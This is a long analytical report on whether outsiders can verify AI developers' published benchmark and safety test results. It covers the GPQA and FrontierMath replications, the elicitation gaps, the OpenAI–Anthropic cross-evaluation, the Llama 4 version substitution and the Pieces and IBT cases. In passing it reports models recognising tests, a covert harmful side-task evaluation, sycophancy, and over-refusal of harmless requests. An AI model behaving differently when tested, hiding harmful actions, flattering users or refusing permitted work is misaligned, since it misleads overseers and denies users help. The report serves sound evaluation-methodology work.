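Outsiders have repeated far more capability tests than safety tests. Many capability tests are public and have one right answer per question, so an outsider can run them without the developer's help and without deciding what counts as harmful. On such tests, outsiders have mostly reproduced the developers' numbers.

### Eight scores on a science test

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, checked reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. From each of eight developers, it took the best-scoring model it had tested that was released between 2023 and 2025.

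| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of Epoch's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
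| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. No model's ratio exceeded 1 in either direction, and a result would have had to exceed 1.96 to be significant at the 5% level. Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

The comparison is much better at ruling out big exaggerations than small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a reported score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to count as significant. If a developer had added three points to its true score, Epoch would have caught it only about one time in five.

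The table does hint at small exaggerations. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's. The score for Mistral Large came from a third party whose figure Mistral endorsed, so the developers came out ahead in six of the seven cases where they did the reporting. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, six or more out of seven would be too high about 6% of the time. On average, the seven scores were 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.9 to 3.1, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. (This treats the reported scores as exact and Epoch's errors as independent.)

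Someone with the developers' answers to each question could make a more precise comparison, because much of Epoch's standard error probably comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and both sides used the same questions.

An extra point or two hardly matters to a company choosing a model for its knowledge of science, but in a safety result, an error of two points would turn Model M's 1% into 3%. A public test such as GPQA also discourages developers from inflating their scores, because anyone can check them. Model M's developer doesn't face that deterrent because it keeps its prompts private.

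ARC Prize also closely matched OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a harness that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning, not with its standard one. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% and the published version 99.99%, while ARC Prize got 99.9% in its own run. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's score at maximum reasoning effort and the published figure is close to its score at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better setting.

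OpenAI's figures for other models were less stable. Fortune found that OpenAI changed one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the announcement from 87.8% to 78% during the afternoon it came out, and later to 83%. A buyer comparing the two companies' models could have seen three different gaps, depending on when they opened the page.

### Why o3 scored 25% for OpenAI and 10% for Epoch

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built. Epoch tested the released model the following April and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3*. With 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's, the 15-point gap is about four standard errors, which is too large for chance to explain.

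Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's higher score may have come from better software around the model, more computing time, or a different selection of problems. The selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290, o3 would have scored 15.5% on Epoch's set even if it had failed every other problem.

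Computing time probably explains much of the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's lower figure. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025). OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but the headline figure was 25%.

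The model had also changed. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, ARC Prize found that the released o3 did significantly worse than that version on its reasoning tests. But a change to o3 probably doesn't fully explain the gap either, since *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored over 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

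Epoch was only partly independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems. OpenAI also has exclusive access to part of the test. Epoch still published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's.

Both scores also come from a faulty test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in its full set and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the set. A re-run of the old version would have repeated the same faults.

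Independent runs can also have faults. When Epoch gave Grok 4 the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, connection errors affected eight of them, and Epoch generally marked such cases as wrong. Grok 4 got one problem right, a score of 2%. Solving all eight affected problems would have raised the score to 19%, though that is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40. Epoch disclosed the errors. If it hadn't, anyone comparing its 2% with a higher number from Grok's developer might have blamed the developer.

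### Testers who got more out of the same model

When a test measures a dangerous capability, a gap between scores is more worrying if the outsider's score is higher. RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, produced an example in early 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* covers the tests Anthropic ran under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reports that the model scored about 0.24 on part of RE-Bench.

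*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* compares that score with two others. Anthropic got 21% with the previous version of the model on the same tasks, whereas METR had earlier got 51% with that version. The gap between the two testers was 30 points, compared with a three-point improvement from the old model to the new one.

Anthropic argued that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR's higher score weakens that argument, because it means Anthropic's score was probably well below what the model could do, but it doesn't refute the argument. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and even METR's score was far below the 100% baseline, the only reference point Anthropic gave.

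The gap between original and repeated results was wider for Meta's hacking tests. In 2024, other researchers repeated some of them using better methods to draw out the model's abilities, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous hacking skills, but Meta had ruled them out based on low scores that couldn't justify that conclusion.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its only test of AI research skills. It then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, with no outsider involved, and got about 0.72. The right figure depends on how people would use the model. For someone who can run it ten times and keep the best result, the right figure is closer to 0.72.

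Critics picked these examples because the gaps were large, so the examples are poor evidence of how common such gaps are. Still, the direction of the gaps fits the developer's incentives. OpenAI's highest o3 score came from a test it used to advertise the model, and it spent heavily on computing for that test. The low scores came from tests where a high score would have meant more safeguards or a delay. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team will look for bugs after a disappointing score on an advertised test but may not after a reassuring score on a dangerous skill.

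This pattern is useful to a regulator but not much use to the homework company, which isn't buying hacking skills. If Model M's developer reports 10% on its hacking exercises, the AI Office should ask how much effort went into the test before it asks anyone to repeat it, because an outsider with the same weak setup would also get about 10%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

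In the most prominent case of AI companies checking each other's safety, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the findings on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the API, and each relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, so the results apply to the models and not to the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

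Anthropic mainly used a Claude-based AI agent that played the user in long simulated conversations. The agent worked from 250 starting scenarios; in one, a financial adviser wants to push risky products on a retired widow. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, almost always without seeing which model had taken part.

Anthropic found no model from either company severely misaligned. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged this. On most tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or going along with them too readily. o3 also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of the extreme scenarios tested.

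The results for o3 were different with another automated tester, which chose its own topics and tried many short conversations. In those tests, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores from the main test are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of scenarios. Clear differences between models are more informative, but how models rank can also depend on which tester is used.

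Some tests put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic used software built for Claude, which wrote tool requests as ordinary text instead of in OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. In another test, models had to complete a harmless task while secretly doing a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at the harmful task much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to software that didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. An outsider who doesn't know how to get a model to perform at its best can therefore make it look less dangerous than it is, as a developer can.

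Some of OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias. One replayed conversations in which people had talked OpenAI's own models into ignoring their instructions. The Claude models did very well on it, slightly better than o3, but the conversations had been chosen because they worked on OpenAI's models, and a person attacking Claude would have said different things.

Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of how often models make up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions but also got more wrong. Whether this makes Claude safer depends on the product. A homework helper that declines most hard questions isn't very useful, but it may be better than one that makes up answers.

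Claude scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models in tests that tried to get round the models' safeguards. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic judge. A second automatic test might have repeated that kind of mistake.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic re-ran a published safety result in these tests. OpenAI regularly publishes its own models' results on some of the tests it used, but Anthropic had published no figure for Claude on those tests that OpenAI could check. Both companies also said they weren't aiming for precise comparisons.

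The exchange did loosely replicate some broad claims. OpenAI had already found that its reasoning models resisted misuse better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic reached much the same conclusion using scenarios and a judge it had built separately. This agreement is better evidence for the claim than OpenAI's numbers alone, but a school district couldn't use it to determine whether the harmful-response rate was 1% or 3%.

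The two companies compete, so neither had an obvious reason to flatter the other. But they showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Each also knew the other was testing its models at the same time, which may have encouraged politeness. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take so much organising. They think publishing test materials would let more people check more models.

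### How few safety results anyone has re-run

It is hard to find a public case of an outsider re-running the test behind a system card's harmful-response rate with the same model, prompts, settings and judge. The closest cases differ in important ways. For instance, Chouldechova and colleagues retested an old Llama model with 50 tries per prompt instead of one, and they were checking a figure from a research paper, not from the model's developer.

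Other outside reviewers examine the developer's reasoning. For its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 review* (2026), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report but did not repeat the tests. It found the evidence generally clear but questioned the strength of the analysis in several places.

Developers sometimes find their own mistakes. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave wrong figures for a coding test, Claude Code Impossible Tasks, until Anthropic corrected them in September. Anthropic had published the right figures four weeks before the correction, in a document about a newer model. An independent re-run would probably have exposed the error, if anyone had been able to do one.

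Governments have also tested models independently, as CAISI did with DeepSeek models in 2025, but an independent test is not necessarily a check on a published number. *Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026, reports that four widely used chatbots, despite their safeguards, gave GAO investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the products. The finding doesn't contradict a low harmful-response rate, because Model M could give harmful answers to 1% of plain requests and still fail against a determined person.

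IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by testing its newer Astra model on the requests behind 325 of the responses, and that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. That may well be true, but nobody independent has verified it, and Astra is not the model GAO tested.

Independent re-runs support a fair amount of trust in scores on public tests with fixed answers, if the tester and the reader assume the same setup. Scores that depend on elicitation have held up much less well, and these are the scores developers use to argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill. There is too little evidence to estimate how often published harmful-response rates are materially wrong.

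That estimate would require more re-runs than anyone seems to have done. Epoch's eight matches came from one capability test. Even if they were a random sample of all published results, up to about 31% of results could still contain a material error, at 95% confidence. To show that the share is below 5%, outsiders would need to re-run 59 randomly chosen results and find no such error (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). They would need more if re-runs miss some errors, as they do when the prompts or the judge are at fault. At the $20,000 per re-run assumed earlier, 59 would cost about $1.2 million.

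## Selective reporting, misleading claims and fabrication

Re-running a random sample of results would show how often they are wrong, but not why. Model M's developer has been honest so far in this example, but it could also have reached its 1% by choosing which results to publish, testing something other than the product, or making the number up. An outsider could reproduce some of these misleading results perfectly.

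Selective reporting can do more harm than fabrication. For example, a developer that leaves out one alarming test can mislead a school district more than a developer that invents a figure close to the right one.

### Leaving out a test, or choosing the best run

In the mildest kind of misreporting, every statement is true. Suppose Model M was tested on 1,000 prompts, 100 on each of ten subjects, and six of its ten harmful answers were about self-harm. If the developer leaves that subject out, it can report four harmful answers in 900, or 0.44%, instead of 1%. A re-run of those 900 prompts would give about the same rate, and the homework company wouldn't know that some of its students' riskiest questions were missing.

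An outsider's best clue to selective reporting is a missing result. If the previous model's system card had a figure for self-harm and the new one doesn't, a buyer can ask why. If the new model handles self-harm badly, a replication with new prompts would reveal that without the developer's help. But only the developer's own files would show whether the developer hid a bad result or never ran the test.

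Developers do sometimes publish results that they might prefer to leave out. According to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026), Meta reported in April 2026 that its model Muse Spark had refused 98% of the requests in a test about biological weapons. Meta also reported that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had found Muse Spark more likely to recognise tests than any other model it had observed. Meta found early evidence that recognising tests might affect the model's behaviour in a few of them, but didn't consider this a reason to delay the release. Apollo's finding gives readers more reason to ask whether Muse Spark refused some of the requests because it recognised the test.

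A developer can run one test several times and publish only the best result. If a test has 1,000 prompts and each has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer from a model, the runs will average ten harmful answers, but the lowest of five runs will average between six and seven. The developer can then report a harmful-answer rate of 0.6% or 0.7%.

Re-runs would correct that number without exposing the trick. Outsiders could repeat the test until they were sure the average was ten, but an honest developer that ran it once would still get six or fewer about one time in eight. A pattern across tests would be more suspicious, because the chance of being that lucky on five unrelated tests is less than 1 in 25,000.

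A developer can lower its reported failure rate much more by choosing among settings than by choosing among runs, which makes no difference if the same ten prompts fail every time. In Beyer and colleagues' automated test, failure rates ran from 71% to 85% across reasonable settings. A developer that tried them all could publish only the 71% and defend its choice, and a re-run with the same settings would reproduce that figure.

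### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and it ranks the models by these votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put the model in second place.

The version of Maverick on LMArena differed from the one Meta released. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and its announcement called it an experimental chat version. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It then added the released version, which ranked around 32nd. Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on particular tests.

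Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving the company after disagreements about its direction. He had recently said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen the testing himself. But his account of the different models matches what Meta admitted.

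Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. LeCun's remark doesn't contradict this denial, because Meta could have kept the test questions out of its training data and still misled people by entering a different model.

A re-run exposes this kind of substitution only if the outsider tests the released model. LMArena was independent of Meta, and its voters judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, but neither safeguard helped because Meta chose the version they saw. Model M's developer could do the same in a safety test by giving an outside evaluator a version that refuses more requests than the one it later releases under the same name. The evaluator's report would be accurate for the version it tested, and the homework company would have no reason to doubt it.

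Checking a different score might not have exposed the problem with Llama 4 either. Epoch's score for Maverick on science questions was close to Meta's, so a buyer who re-ran only that test would probably have concluded that Meta's numbers were sound.

### A hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000

A company can also state a rate that its evidence doesn't support. The rate might be right, but neither the company nor its customers would have good reason to believe it.

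Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for summarising patients' conditions and treatment and drafting clinical notes, over error rates it advertised. The company claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two figures are the same proportion.

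The state alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

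It takes a great deal of checking to support such a low rate. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To get that below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. (This assumes that the rate counts errors per summary. Counting them per sentence would change the sums.)

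Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare, but someone still had to check them. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of good summaries, as Model M's first judge did, it would raise about 200 false alarms per 100,000 summaries, and people would have to sort through them to find at most one real error.

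A hospital could disprove the figure much more easily than Pieces could prove it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would have a 63% chance of finding at least one severe error. At the advertised rate, the chance would be about 1%, so a single severe error would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none would be much less informative, because it would rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, 300 times the advertised limit.

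The hospital and the company would also have to agree on what "severe" means. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it used an independently developed system for classifying hallucinations by severity, and that the industry had no standard one (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). A hospital that counted more kinds of error as severe could find many more of them, and Pieces could fairly reply that it had used a different definition.

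### What Pieces agreed to

Texas and Pieces settled the case with an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which they asked a district court to approve in late August 2024 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). Pieces paid no penalty, but for five years it must explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculates them. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, and it may not make misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy.

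Law firms differ on whether Texas's settlement with Pieces requires an independent check of the company's advertised metrics. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) lists the terms as if an independent auditor must substantiate the metrics. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the auditor as an alternative to explaining them. The second reading seems more likely, since neither Rangel nor The HIPAA Journal mentions an auditor among the company's duties. If it is right, Pieces could comply by publishing a definition and a method, and the rate could remain unreplicated.

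Pieces did not admit liability, so the settlement doesn't establish that its advertised hallucination rate was false. The company told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated the rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which by the company's account dealt only with hallucination rates and did not mention product safety.

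### Safeguard claims with no number

Oregon and Virginia have since used similar consumer-protection laws against the companies behind the chatbot Grok. In lawsuits announced in November 2026, they allege that SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies told users that their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Oregon's complaint cites a model card (another name for a system card) that described safeguards meant to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material.

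An outsider can't check a claim like that by re-running a test, because it doesn't refer to a particular one. The claim may also be literally true, since a developer can build safeguards that are meant to refuse requests but often fail to. An outsider who tried to measure how often the safeguards failed could create illegal images in the process.

Some of the evidence about Grok comes from public use. A nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days. The nonprofit did not assess whether the people in the images had consented, so its estimate can't show how many images the safeguards should have stopped.

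Claims against a developer need checking too. Oregon, citing the Washington Post, alleges that xAI's entire safety organisation had only two or three people before the company launched its image generator in August 2025. Robinson points out that the Post was describing a narrower AI safety team, and that it also reported that senior leaders handled other safety duties. The companies can still contest the allegations. A spokesperson said the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to defeat its safeguards.

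As Robinson describes them, the lawsuits concern statements about safeguards and, in Oregon, product design. None is about invented test results.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

The best-known case of invented safety data is that of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a toxicology laboratory near Chicago. In the early 1970s, it was the largest of its kind in the United States and did perhaps a third of the country's toxicology testing. Makers of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals paid it to test their products on animals, then sent its reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

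The agencies read the reports, but they usually didn't examine the laboratory's raw records or repeat its studies. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer could take two years and require hundreds of rats. Officials who approved a product therefore relied on a report from a laboratory the manufacturer had paid, much as the AI Office relies on a Model Report.

In 1976, Adrian Gross, a scientist at the FDA, became suspicious of an IBT rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen. In the laboratory's records, investigators found animals listed as dead that reappeared alive in later entries. They also found the abbreviation "TBD", which meant "too badly decomposed". Staff had left dead animals in their cages until nobody could examine the tissue properly. Some reports also contained results for tests that nobody had done.

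Over the next several years, government reviewers rejected more than two-thirds of the hundreds of longer-term IBT studies that they audited. Not all of these were fabricated, because a study could also fail for missing records or careless work. Manufacturers had to replace the invalid studies that their products' approvals depended on. This took well into the 1980s, and most of the products stayed on sale in the meantime. A jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud in 1983. The scandal also helped bring about the rules known as good laboratory practice.

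Repeating IBT's studies would not have reliably exposed its fabrication. If a chemical was harmless, a new study would have found the same thing as an invented report that it was harmless. Similarly, if Model M's developer never ran its test and guessed 1% when the true rate was 1.2%, a re-run would probably give a result close to the guess. An outsider who asked for the 1,000 answers would have a better chance of catching the developer, who would then have to invent those too.

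The comparison with IBT also has limits. IBT could save the cost of keeping and examining hundreds of animals by inventing results. Model M's developer would save very little by inventing a harmful-response rate, since asking 1,000 questions is cheap. It would save more by inventing the results of a biology test that needed experts and several weeks of work.

### The allegations against Delve

A company could also report its test result truthfully but buy a false audit to make the result look better supported. Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certifications, faces allegations that it sold something similar, though for data security rather than AI safety tests.

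Many business customers won't buy software without a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's security controls. A Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period of time. The buyer usually sees the report but not the evidence behind it.

In March 2026, an anonymous group that included Delve customers accused the company of fabricating compliance reports. The group had a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of clients' documents. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were also identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

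DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company Delve wrote the tests and conclusions itself and that audit firms simply signed them, although auditors are supposed to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. The group claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two firms, Accorp or Gradient, over the previous six months.

Delve denies the claims. It told customers and the press that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It says that what the group calls fake evidence is standard templates, and that customers can choose their own auditors.

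The number 493 makes identical text look like stronger evidence than it is. Auditors often use standard wording, so two companies with similar controls could honestly receive similar reports. The repeated missing word shows that the conclusions came from a common source, but it doesn't show that the tests were skipped. The more serious allegations are that conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence. Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers could settle both allegations.

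DeepDelver's account is also unflattering to Delve's customers. The author's employer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It also closed deals using a public security page that, the author says, listed measures the company had never taken. If that is right, the companies buying from Delve's customers had the least chance of noticing a problem, because each would have received a single report, and the repeated text became obvious only when someone compared hundreds.

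Chio (2026) writes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven on 21 May 2026. Chio, who runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, adds that at least one public company had reportedly cited a Delve report in its filings to investors. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief operating officer as saying that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it. The split doesn't establish that the allegations are true, because an investor can leave for many reasons.

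If Model M's developer bought a false audit, a re-run would show whether the 1% figure was roughly right but not whether the auditor had looked at anything. If the developer's results happened to be sound, the false audit could go unnoticed for years. If a genuine audit would catch 80% of material errors, a clean one lowers a 5% chance of error to about 1%, as a matching re-run would. If one audit in five were a sham that passed everything, a clean audit would lower that chance only to about 1.9%.

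### Whether a leading developer has invented safety results

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a leading AI developer inventing safety test results. The closest case among large developers is Llama 4, but it involved real scores from unreleased models on capability tests. Anthropic corrected wrong coding-test figures in 2025, but there is no sign that it made them up.

The lack of confirmed fabrication cases would mean more if outsiders had re-run many safety results or read the logs behind them. Suppose developers had fabricated three published results, and each had a 5% chance of being exposed. The chance that all three would still be secret is 0.95³, or about 86%. If thorough outside checks raised each result's chance of exposure to 80%, that chance would fall to 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the lack of confirmed cases would be good evidence that fabrication is rare.

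There are other reasons to think fabrication is rare. At a large developer, several employees may see the logs of an important test, and any of them could report an invented number. Developers also publish findings that embarrass them, as Meta did with Muse Spark, which would be odd for a company willing to make up its results.

A developer that wants a better number has little need to invent one. It can drop a subject, choose a favourable setting or give the evaluator a more cautious version of the model, with much less risk of a fraud case if someone finds out. This makes fabrication less likely, but it doesn't make the published number trustworthy. A regulator with time for only one request should probably ask for a list of every test the developer ran, including unpublished ones.

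## How a result can be made checkable and spot-checked

An outsider can't check Model M's 1% from the number alone, and some of what a check requires will be lost unless the developer saves it. Providers withdraw old versions of a model, and an outsider can't reconstruct the instructions given to a judge from a percentage. The developer should decide what to save before the test starts, though it doesn't have to publish everything it saves.

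### What to publish and what to keep

| Part of the test | Publish | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host and test date | The weights |
| Prompts | Their number, source and a random sample | The full set, sealed |
| Settings | System prompt, randomness, tries per prompt, tools, safeguards | The code and configuration files |
| Judge | Model, instructions, scoring rule, agreement with human labels | Every verdict |
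| Answers | A random sample, redacted if necessary | All of them |
| Exclusions | How many runs the testers dropped, and why | The dropped runs |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval and number of runs | The result for each prompt |

The developer can keep the prompts secret and still prove later that it hasn't swapped them. To do this, it publishes a *hash* of the file that contains them, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash.

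Readers can easily overlook exclusions. Suppose Model M's developer started with 1,030 prompts and dropped 30 because the connection timed out. If all 30 would have drawn harmful answers, the rate would be 40 in 1,030, or 3.9%, rather than 10 in 1,000, or 1%. That is very unlikely, but a reader who doesn't know about the dropped prompts can't ask how they might have changed the result.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends disclosing much the same information, plus any conflict of interest.

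### STREAM, and what three system cards left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on advice from 23 experts in governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test addresses, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model performed, a comparison such as human performance, and how the developer interprets the results.

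A system card earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. On thresholds, for example, it earns half a point for stating whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous skill. To earn the full point, it must give the threshold scores, justify them, and say whether the developer set them before or after running the test. In one of STREAM's sample answers, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting.

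STREAM assesses only how a test is reported. McCaslin and colleagues note that a model card can comply with it while describing a badly flawed test, as long as the card gives reviewers enough information to spot the flaws.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, eight more were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No card included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

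The cards were also uneven. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The highest score on any test was 11 of 23 for Anthropic's card and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's.

Some of the missing details could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's card gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on a virology test, 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped build the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored published guidance.

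Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (The virology comparison is loose, because the experts had taken the harder version.)

Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and they judged the cards against a checklist that didn't exist when the companies wrote them, but they let the companies comment before publication. They picked cards that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average card was probably worse. Newer models have since replaced all three models, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

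### NIST's guidance on automated tests

NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks on any subject. It is voluntary, and NIST says consistent practices in this area are "only beginning to emerge". *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends that testers write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also report a confidence interval or standard error and claim no more than the test supports. The draft treats the choice of whether to allow internet access during a test as particularly consequential.

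Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes another of the draft's recommendations, that testers consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. The homework company could use these results to see whether Model M's ten failures all concerned one subject. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to become a basic requirement, because failures that recur on the same tasks are easier for a developer to fix than unpredictable ones.

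NIST's AI 800-3 offers a statistical model that, according to NIST, often measures the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes a separate NIST draft with templates for documenting models and datasets. That draft was open for comment until 16 September 2026.

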